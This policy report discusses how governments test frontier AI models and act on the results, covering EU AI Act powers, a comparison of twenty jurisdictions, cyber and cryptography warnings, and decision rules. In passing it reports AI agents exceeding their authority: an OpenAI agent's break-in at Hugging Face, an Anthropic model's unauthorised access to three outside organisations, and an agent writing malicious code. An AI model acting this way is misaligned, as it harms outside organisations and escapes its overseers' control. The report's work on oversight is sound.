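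UK AISI estimated how far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by matching each leading open model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a gap of nearly seven months. For models released from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI did not tune its methods to the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

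The gap may differ in other fields. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind.

At least one open model soon reproduced the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, although UK AISI had warned that open models might not. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download about five months after Mythos 5 and matched it in AISI's tests.

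A state can use the best open model as a rough lower limit on what closed models can do. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7) and 2^(7/4.7)). This estimate is only an average, and a ministry that relied on it in April would have underestimated the two new models. The lag is also measured from release to release, and developers may use a model internally for some time before releasing it.

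Staff can also learn some of what to look for in a closed model's logs by studying an open model's, because Järviniemi and colleagues found problems like those of Mythos 5 in models from other developers. But the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, so a ministry should not assume that a closed model misbehaves as often as an open one.

Testing open models reveals little about closed models' safeguards. A developer can monitor users, filter their requests and ban them only while it controls access to the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes open models as a few months behind on capability and far behind on safety. A ministry that had tested only GLM-5.2 would have no basis for judging how well Opus 5.5's filters work.

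Progress in open models may depend on access to closed ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security firm, suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on their output. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion is unproven. If it is right, American limits on foreign access to closed models could also slow progress in open ones.

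China could also restrict future releases. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it might do so if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Beijing could not recall existing copies, and a ministry can easily store its own, since even Kimi K3's parameters would fit on one or two ordinary hard drives. But a stored model would not improve, so it would soon fall behind newer models.

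## What legal powers let a government act on a finding?

Testing a model gives a government no control over it. If a ministry finds a dangerous fault in a closed model, only the developer can retrain the model, tighten its filters or take it off the market. A ministry with no legal power over the developer can ask the developer to act, or it can warn everyone else.

### Six powers and the evidence they need

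A law can give a government six main powers over a developer. The stronger ones usually cost the developer more, so the developer has more reason to challenge them in court and the government needs better evidence to use them.

| Power | What the developer is likely to argue | Expertise the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Require information | The request is vague or goes beyond the law | A lawyer, and an engineer who knows what records developers keep |
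| Require access | Documents would have been enough, or the government cannot keep the model secure | Engineers who can specify the version, safeguards and tools, and run a secure test |
| Appoint outside experts | The experts are unqualified or work for a rival | Someone who can choose experts and check their reports |
| Order changes | The danger is exaggerated, or the change would not reduce it | Specialists who can test the model before and after the change |
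| Stop a release or withdraw a model | A milder measure would have been enough | All of the above, plus a repeated test and a full record of it |
| Fine | The company broke no rule, or was not at fault | Lawyers and investigators, with technical staff as witnesses |

Judges tend to ask whether the government followed the required procedure, heard the company's side and had evidence that could support its conclusion. They seldom redo the technical assessment themselves. A government can therefore lose a case even when its finding is sound, for example because nobody recorded which version of the model the testers used.

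Two people can write a good information request if one is an engineer who knows what test logs exist. If they ask for "all safety information", the developer may send a thousand pages it has already published. They will learn more if they ask for the logs of every run of one test on the released version, including runs the developer abandoned.

To order a change to a model, a regulator needs evidence that the model is dangerous and that the change would help. Suppose it orders a developer to add a filter that blocks requests for attack code. The developer could show that hospital cybersecurity staff make the same requests for good reasons, and that an attacker can get around the filter by rewording the request. The regulator therefore needs to test the filter before issuing the order.

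To order a withdrawal, the regulator also has to explain why a filter would not have been enough. The developer will hire its own statisticians, who could easily challenge a finding based on ten attempts. A fine is less urgent because it punishes past conduct, so investigators can take years to build the case. It does little to stop a dangerous model in the meantime, but the threat of a fine often makes a company comply with orders made under the other five powers.

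### The EU's powers step by step

The EU AI Act provides all six powers. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. They must test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

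The process usually begins with a request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

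The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds. The office can check whether a company is complying with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, whether or not that information is sufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may demand access to the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

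The European Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluations and fining proceedings in a separate regulation, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation covers how companies must give access, how the Commission selects experts, and how a company can see the evidence and respond. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would have let the Commission demand model weights and access to the machines that host the model. That would be the deepest kind of technical access, and the office would need very good security to use it.

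If the evaluation finds a problem, *Article 93* lets the European Commission require the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. An order to reduce a risk requires an Article 92 evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat this condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could recall a model it had never evaluated. That would be unwise, because every measure must be "necessary and appropriate" and a court would ask how the Commission knew that the recall met this standard.

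If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding against them. Someone at the AI Office still has to judge whether the promised change would reduce the risk. A weak promise could be worse than none, because in accepting it the Commission declares that it has no further grounds for action.

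The Act calls these steps "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four offences: breaking the rules, failing to answer an information request properly, refusing access and ignoring a required measure.

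To fine a company, the Commission has to show that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For the other measures, a recital in the Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks, which requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to hear the company first.

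Suppose the developer has four weeks to supply documents, the AI Office needs three weeks to consult the Board and arrange access, testing takes three weeks, and the Commission spends five weeks hearing the company and drafting its decision. Even if the process started on the day of release, an order would take 15 weeks, or about three and a half months. If the gap is at the short end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills could appear only two weeks after the order.

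In the summer of 2026 the EU added powers to match the AI Office's new duties over AI systems built on in-house models and AI inside very large platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes powers to inspect, to accept binding commitments and to impose fines and repeated penalty payments. Under a draft from 12 October, the Commission would have five years to fine a company, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The AI Office's recent staff contracts last at most six years, so everyone who opened a case on such a contract might have left before it closed, and the office will need records that someone new to the case can follow.

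### What the Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's obligations on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations themselves. The AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls such dialogue the first tool of choice and says that the office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

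The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The answers about access could help an evaluation body that struggles to get enough time with a model.

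These requests were modest steps. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that they went mainly to firms that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, so companies that were already cooperating may not have received any. On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It isn't clear whether ENISA got access through a legal demand or by agreement.

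In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, connects the requests to two incidents from the summer, the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. A regulator without the power to compel disclosure would have had to accept those documents or hope for better ones.

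Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the OpenAI agent was being tested at the time, while much of the Act concerns models on the EU market. If the developers are right to contest the Act's coverage, the Commission may have little power over a model when testers most want to examine it.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Three months after the first requests, it had not publicly begun a formal evaluation, issued an order or imposed a fine. That pace is too slow for a danger that spreads within months, though it may be sensible caution in a new regulator.

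### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Few other governments have even the power to ask. The most detailed evidence comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues. It covers the EU and 19 countries that host no frontier developer, including the UK, Japan, Korea, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from original texts and had outside experts check the results for every jurisdiction. When a full search turned up nothing, they recorded that as a finding.

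They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which only six, or 4 per cent, are in binding law. Four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of those four, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's AI Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. The remaining two cover the AI Office's own checks and audits of AI in Brazilian courts.

The provisions also leave much of the testing to those with the most to lose from a bad result. Ninety of the 136 allow or require self-assessment, while 30 allow or require an independent third party. Most of the provisions specify a kind of test but not what counts as passing, so a regulator that ordered a change would have to defend its own threshold if challenged in court.

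Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues sort the main approaches into four groups:

| Approach | Examples | What follows a bad test result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on developers | EU | The AI Office can demand changes, and the Commission can fine |
| The state tests models by agreement | UK, Japan, Canada | The state can publish or warn, and the developer decides what to change |
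| The state publishes test methods | Singapore, India | Nothing, unless a company chooses to act |
| An existing authority uses its power over suppliers or licensed firms | Australia, United Arab Emirates | The buyer or the licensed firm may have to act |

The count of eleven makes the situation look slightly worse than it is. France and Germany are among the ten countries whose institutes have no enforcement powers, but the AI Office can act on their behalf. An institute also does not need its own powers if a regulator will use its findings, as Ofcom did with AISI's work in its letter about Mythos Preview. The main gap is that Ofcom could direct operators of essential services but not Anthropic.

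The study has other limits. It ended three days before the EU's powers took effect, and it recorded laws rather than how officials apply them. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a government without binding law may still have some control. The researchers chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not represent all countries. They based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores best. The text and the summary table are also inconsistent about Taiwan, as only one of them lists any evaluation provisions.

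The study's most important limit is probably that it excludes defence and national security law. The export controls that the US used against Anthropic in June are close to that category, and other states may have similar emergency powers that the study would not have counted.

### What Korea's Article 30 requires

The paper is inconsistent about Korea. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its evaluation section lists Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty.

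The wording of the Korean act supports the abstract. As enacted, Article 30 lets the science ministry support voluntary schemes for verifying and certifying AI. Under the same article, companies should make an effort to obtain certification before they offer "high-impact" AI, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as medical care or hiring. It may have been counted because it is in a binding statute, but a duty to make an effort is very hard to enforce, since a company that tried and failed to get certified would have complied.

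Article 32 comes closer to requiring evaluation. Companies whose models exceed a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and report the results to the ministry. Schwab and colleagues treat such duties as risk assessment rather than evaluation, though it is hard to assess a model's risks without testing it. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to correct it. But as enacted, the maximum fine for defying such an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. The order itself and the bad publicity from ignoring it would probably matter more.

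### The UK's voluntary model and the American bills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models well but cannot compel developers to do anything. Relying on goodwill may help it learn more, because a company has less to fear from showing a fault to a body that cannot fine it. But AISI cannot insist on a change if the developer disagrees with its finding. By October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

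The American centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), also works by voluntary agreement, but members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the bill's maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation per day. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a 3 per cent fine on the EU model would be $1.2 billion. A single violation under the bill would have to continue for 4,800 days, or about 13 years, to reach that amount, though a regulator could count several violations at once.

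Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three other proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by early December.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
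- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model. The company would have to wait for an answer, so the regulator would need enough staff to give one quickly.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Evaluators inside a company could see models months before release, read internal records and talk to engineers, none of which an outside tester can count on. They could also notice if the company ran a test and left it out of its report. But they would need to be as skilled as the people they were watching, and after a year of working alongside them, they might start to share their view of the risks. Placing two evaluators at each of five companies would require ten such people before the government had done any independent testing. Most of the bill's measures would take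 18 months to begin.

The EU may be considering something similar. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. Evaluators inside American companies would help other governments only if the US government shared what the evaluators learned.

### Whether staff or duties should come first

Most governments have built capacity first and left testing duties for later. In the study by Schwab and colleagues, 23 of the 136 evaluation provisions set up institutes, programmes or toolkits without requiring any testing. The UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore have all built capacity first.

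There are good reasons to build expertise before granting legal powers. Officials who have never tested a model are likely to write bad rules about testing. Many provisions name a test but no pass mark, which suggests that this has already happened. A new regulator without the staff to defend its evidence may also lose its first case, giving later developers a precedent to cite. The EU shows the risk of granting powers first, since its AI Office was still short of staff when its powers began.

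Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, doubts that such duties are worth pursuing. He thinks that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. Chile's experience gives his view some support. A bill that would make evaluation mandatory has been before the legislature since 2024. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the government's revised text, and two local experts expect the bill to go no further in its present form.

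The argument for imposing legal duties on companies first is that, without them, government staff depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Schwab and colleagues conclude that outside the EU the main gap is in "authority rather than in capability". A Canadian expert told them that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Waiting for a crisis before legislating is also risky because laws take years to pass, and Brazil's AI bill has been in its legislature for more than three years.

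In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. They also want it to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their own models. Without that capacity, requiring companies to report test results may only give regulators more claims they cannot check.

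Much of the disagreement comes from treating the six powers as a package. A government needs a lawyer and an engineer to use a power to require information, and the logs it obtains make every later recruit more useful. To withdraw models, it needs a team that can repeat a decisive test and defend it in court. A government could therefore pass the information power early, add a power of access once it can test securely, and bring the stronger powers into force when it has the people to use them. The EU did something similar when it left a year between the start of developers' duties and the start of its own power to enforce them.

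The main risk of this approach is that the later stages never take effect. A government can reduce this risk by writing the start dates into the original law, so that ministers would need a new vote to delay them. The EU set dates this way and still postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in 2026, but its powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

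## What can a government do about a model built abroad?

A government with no authority over a developer still has authority over hospitals, banks, electricity companies and its own offices. Schwab and colleagues found that existing duties in the 20 jurisdictions they studied fall mainly on organisations that use, buy or distribute AI. Four in five of the public bodies involved have mandates that predate the idea of regulating general-purpose AI. A bank supervisor can therefore often act at once, under a law its staff already know well.

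### Actions that need no power over the developer

| Action | Evidence it needs | Who must understand the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | One credible report, even if the exact numbers are uncertain | A cyber specialist and someone who can write for the public |
| Urgent patching | Confirmation that a flaw exists and that the patch works | Security engineers at the cyber agency and at each operator |
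| Instructions to banks and critical infrastructure | A credible danger to the kind of system they run | The supervisor's technical staff and a lawyer |
| Conditions on public purchases | Reasonable doubt, if all bidders face the same rule | Purchasing officials and an engineer who can check bidders' documents |
| Limits on a particular use | Tests that resemble that use | Practitioners, such as doctors, and the regulator's lawyer |
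| Starting an emergency plan | Two independent findings, or an attack in progress | A duty officer, a minister and a specialist whom both can reach at night |
| Request to the developer or its home state | Enough detail for the developer to reproduce the problem | A diplomat with a specialist in the room |

A government needs the least evidence to issue warnings, because AI-assisted attackers have mostly used familiar weaknesses. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the campaigns observed so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an AI agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, using mostly open-source tools.

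Patching is harder, since AI may now find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If a hospital learns of 60 flaws a month and can fix 40, its backlog grows by 20 a month. The cyber agency can help most by telling the hospital which 40 to fix first. To do that, it needs to know which flaws attackers are exploiting rather than how the model works.

Before a government gives a power company instructions based on a test, it needs to look closely at what the test covered. AISI's first Mythos Preview results could have justified ordering the company to secure its office network, but not to shut down its industrial control systems.

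Purchasing rules can influence a foreign supplier that wants the contract. From 2027, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, will approve the most critical security products only if they address the threat from quantum computers. The same requirement will apply to other products from 2028. The draft EU Quantum Act would also set new rules for public IT purchases, according to Netzwoche's *EU-Kommission legt Gesetz zur Förderung der Quantenindustrie vor* (2026).

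Purchasing rules may achieve less with AI models. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it. A ministry that asks for a risk assessment may get one without getting a safer model. The ministry would do better to set conditions it can check for itself, such as keeping its own logs, being told when the version changes, and being able to switch the product off.

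A government can also limit how a model is used before it causes any harm, though lawmakers seldom write limits that way. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone misuses it. A health ministry could still let a model draft discharge letters but not change prescriptions, and relax the limit after a successful trial. Such limits do more to prevent accidents than attacks, because criminals will ignore them.

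Officials can write an emergency plan without evidence about any particular model. The plan should cover losing access to a model as well as being attacked with one, since foreign customers lost access to two Anthropic models without warning in June 2026. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations, for example, should know how to schedule them by hand the morning after it loses access.

The success of a diplomatic request depends heavily on which country makes it. British lobbying helped reverse the American hold on AISI's testing in October, but a smaller country might have waited much longer. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiating guarantees of access beforehand. A small state could also ask for things that are easy for the developer to provide, such as a contact available at night and prompt notice of attacks on the state's organisations. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign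 in September 2025, about two months before it told the public, and it could see activity on its own service that no foreign agency could.

### Responses to the Mythos models

Every country had reason to worry about Mythos Preview, whether or not its government could test the model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that the model had on its own found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

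| Body | Access to a Mythos model | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Preview in April and Mythos 5 by July, but not Mythos 5.1 before its release | Published test results and their limits |
| British ministers and Ofcom | Through AISI's findings | Wrote to business leaders on 15 April and operators of essential services on 21 April |
| New Zealand's cyber agency | Not needed for its advice | Advised senior leaders and network defenders on 23 April |
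| ENISA, the EU's cyber agency | Mythos 5 by 11 September | Tested the model |

The UK tested the model in detail, but this made little difference to its advice, which was much like New Zealand's. A government without access to the model therefore lost little in April, provided someone there could read AISI's account and adapt it.

Access to the model would matter more for a disruptive instruction. Suppose a central bank is considering whether to make every bank spend a weekend on emergency updates. AISI's April test used an undefended network, so it was weak evidence about a large bank whose security staff watch the network all night, but stronger evidence about a small payments company with one administrator. A central bank that could test the model on copies of both networks might order only the payments company to install the updates.

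Without access to Mythos, the central bank could ask software suppliers which products had new flaws and when fixes would arrive. It could also test the copies with the best open-weight model, though a failed attack would be weak evidence that Mythos would fail too. Its supervisors would need to know how banks' systems connect, because a fault at one shared payments provider could stop dozens of banks.

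ENISA was testing Mythos 5 five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. By then the results were more useful for planning than as an early warning.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Encryption and digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some widely used schemes while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which cover newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

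Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned operators of the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to those newer methods. According to *On Time Machines and Law* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), the notice set no target year, and an accompanying statement by three US agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms. A foreign ministry reading both documents would have known that something was weak but not what to replace first.

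Britain had more information. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its cyber agency, the NCSC, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

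The NCSC needed people who knew the research well enough to recognise an old result before it could call the discovery new. It also needed mathematicians who specialise in breaking codes to confirm that the discovery was valid, and they needed either the method or a way to test it. In one test that does not reveal the method, an agency creates 20 pairs of keys, gives the discoverers only the public halves and asks for the secret ones. Nobody could guess even one secret key, so correct answers would show that the attack works.

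Working out who could use an attack takes a further calculation. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the attack breaks a 400-bit key in an hour on one machine, and that each extra 20 bits doubles the time. A 1,000-bit key would then take 2^30 hours, or about 120,000 years, on one machine. With a million machines it would take about 45 days, which a large state might manage but a criminal gang almost certainly could not. A calculation of this kind could support Whitehouse's view that the threat would remain a matter of national security.

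It isn't clear whether the NCSC ran its own tests or found the American analysis convincing. Either way, the work required cryptographers with security clearance rather than specialists in AI evaluation. A core team in a technology ministry would probably have to borrow them from an intelligence agency or a university.

It also isn't clear which other governments the US briefed. On 4 December, ANSSI published an opinion based on public research, including four papers that Anthropic had released that week. One described an attack on the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. ANSSI found that the attack would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations, compared with an estimated 2^256 electrons in the universe, and far more computation than the best known attacks. So ANSSI could reassure French organisations about the standards they were moving to without needing to know the American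 secret.

ANSSI also recommended hybrid encryption, which combines an established method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. This is sensible because either method could turn out to be weak. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing within ten years, the chance of both failing would be 1 per cent. The true risk would probably be higher, because the same progress in AI could weaken both.

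In November, Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, described a transition to quantum-safe cryptography lasting until 2035 in *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reported on 3 December that the agency recommended a fast and consistent switch. The next day, Claessens (2026) reported in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that German authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines. Germany's financial supervisor then issued a notice about the threat from quantum computers, according to *Bafin warnt vor Risiken durch Quantencomputer* (2026).

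The European Commission said it shared the NSA's concerns and called for quick adoption of the Quantum Act, which it had already drafted. Gaveas (2026) noted in *Κομισιόν* that the Commission kept 2030 as the target for critical infrastructure but did not make clear whether it had begun to upgrade its own encryption.

Britain had been briefed, but it also kept its end-of-2030 deadline for moving the highest-priority systems, which Whitehouse stressed was not optional. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their move forward by years, to the first half of 2027. Technology companies can replace their software faster than a hospital can replace its equipment, but these companies also know exactly what they found. An unbriefed government could reasonably treat their haste as a reason to start sooner.

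A briefing would help such a government most in deciding which systems to replace first. Suppose a ministry has 400 systems, 60 of which use the weak method, and can replace 20 a month. If it knew which 60 these were, it could replace them in three months. If it worked in random order, about 30 of them would remain after ten months.

Other governments may find it hard to get more evidence. *Les progrès IA sur la cryptographie sont graves* (Lausson, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. These measures may slow criminals, but they also make it harder for a foreign agency to look for the weakness on its own. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that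 European officials and researchers fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies as the final judges of their digital security.

### Decision rules agreed in advance

A government can save time in a crisis by deciding beforehand which evidence will trigger which action. The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for dangers that could spread widely and be hard to reverse. A state that cannot change the model would use these thresholds to trigger protective measures at home.

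An action is worth taking when the probability that the danger is real is higher than the action's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. For example, officials in a country of ten million people with 200 hospitals, water companies and power companies might estimate that urgent patching would cost €4 million and prevent €40 million in losses if a new model could take over their networks. Patching is then worthwhile if the probability that the model can do this is above 10 per cent. Cutting off suppliers' remote access for two weeks would cost €60 million and prevent a further €80 million in losses, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 75 per cent.

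The officials then estimate how far a test result should change their minds. Suppose 100 of 2,000 new models, or 5 per cent, could take over a typical operator's network. An outside test correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 190 of the other 1,900. Of the 280 flagged models, 90, or 32 per cent, are dangerous.

The country's own team then repeats the test on a copy of a local operator's network. This second test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Of the 280 models, it flags 72 dangerous ones and 19 harmless ones, so 79 per cent of the models that both tests flag are dangerous. If the second test does not flag a model, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 18 out of 189, or 9.5 per cent.

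| Evidence | Probability of danger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A new model without test results | 5% | Routine security advice |
| A trusted body reports at least three takeovers of a defended network in ten attempts | 32% | Operators patch within 72 hours |
| The country's own test also succeeds | 79% | Operators cut off suppliers' remote access for two weeks |
| The country's own test fails | 9.5% | The government lifts the patching order |

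The case for patching is less sensitive to errors in the estimates than the case for cutting off remote access. If the outside test wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless models instead of 10, the probability that the model is dangerous is still about 14 per cent after that test, which is enough to justify patching. After both tests it is only 56 per cent, too low to justify cutting off remote access. The two tests may also share a fault, such as a lack of realistic defenders on either network, in which case the second success adds much less evidence than the calculation assumes.

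About two-thirds of the patching orders would be false alarms. With 12 important models a year, the country would issue one or two orders annually, and operators would probably tolerate them if officials explained the odds beforehand.

A rule like this lets a small country do the hardest thinking before a crisis. Writing it takes a statistician, a cyber specialist, an economist and people who run the networks. A duty officer then only has to check whether a report meets the rule's conditions. These should cover the version of the model, the number of attempts, whether attackers can get the model without its safeguards, and which organizations' tests count.

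The team should review the rule at least every six months. On 30 March 2026, the NCSC reported that no public model had completed its simulated attack on a company. Just over two weeks later, British ministers wrote to businesses about Mythos Preview. One leading model after another would soon have triggered a rule based on The Last Ones, the undefended network that Preview took over.

The rule should also cover missing evidence. If a developer refuses access for the repeat test, the patching order could stay in force while the team tests a similar open-weight model. A joint warning from two trusted cyber agencies should also count as evidence, because a rule that accepted only published test results would have excluded the December cryptography warning. Ministers should be able to depart from the rule only if they give written reasons.

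### How ready governments are for an emergency

Few governments seem ready to carry out such a rule. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it reviewed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of arrangements for controlling how organisations deploy AI and what they allow it to do. It also found clear gaps in emergency response, reviews after incidents, and cross-border exercises. Governments often keep emergency plans secret, so some countries may be better prepared than they appear from public documents.

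Schwab and colleagues also found that legal reporting rules generally lack a way to combine small connected incidents, a duty to report near misses, and a way to escalate cases where the harm would be irreversible. If an AI agent broke into ten clinics and did a little damage at each, the clinics might not have to report it, and the health ministry could miss the pattern. AISI's July incident, in which a maintainer refused an agent's malicious code, was a near miss.

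A cyber agency can find some of its own gaps at little expense by sending all 200 operators a practice alert on a Friday afternoon and counting how many have acted by Monday. A 72-hour patching order would do little for operators whose only contact address is an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

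## What can be left to outside evaluators?

A rule that requires operators to patch their systems when a trusted body reports a dangerous result works only if the government trusts the right bodies. Few small states will run the decisive test themselves, so most will either pay an outside evaluator or rely on published evaluations. Outsiders can do most of the evaluation, but a government still needs people who can judge whether it was done well.

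### The intelligent customer

The British nuclear industry calls an organisation an intelligent customer if its own staff can oversee the work it contracts out. A company licensed to run a nuclear site can hire contractors for almost any task, but it remains legally responsible for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which issues the licences, therefore expects the company to understand why it needs the work, specify it, supervise the contractor and review the results.

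In 1998, after a digger cut a power cable at the Dounreay nuclear site in northern Scotland, safety inspectors audited the site and made 143 recommendations. They found that its operator had weakened its own technical base by handing so much work to contractors. In 2011 a House of Commons committee described a similar problem with British government computer systems. It said departments lacked in-house IT skills and contracted out too much, which it called "a recipe for rip-offs".

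A ministry that buys AI tests has to set the question itself, because a contractor left to choose will probably run the benchmark it already has. The question should be more specific than "Is this model safe for hospitals?" It could ask whether the model, with its safeguards off and $1,000 of computing per attempt, can get from a receptionist's computer to the patient records while two administrators watch the alarms. Writing such a question takes someone who knows hospital networks.

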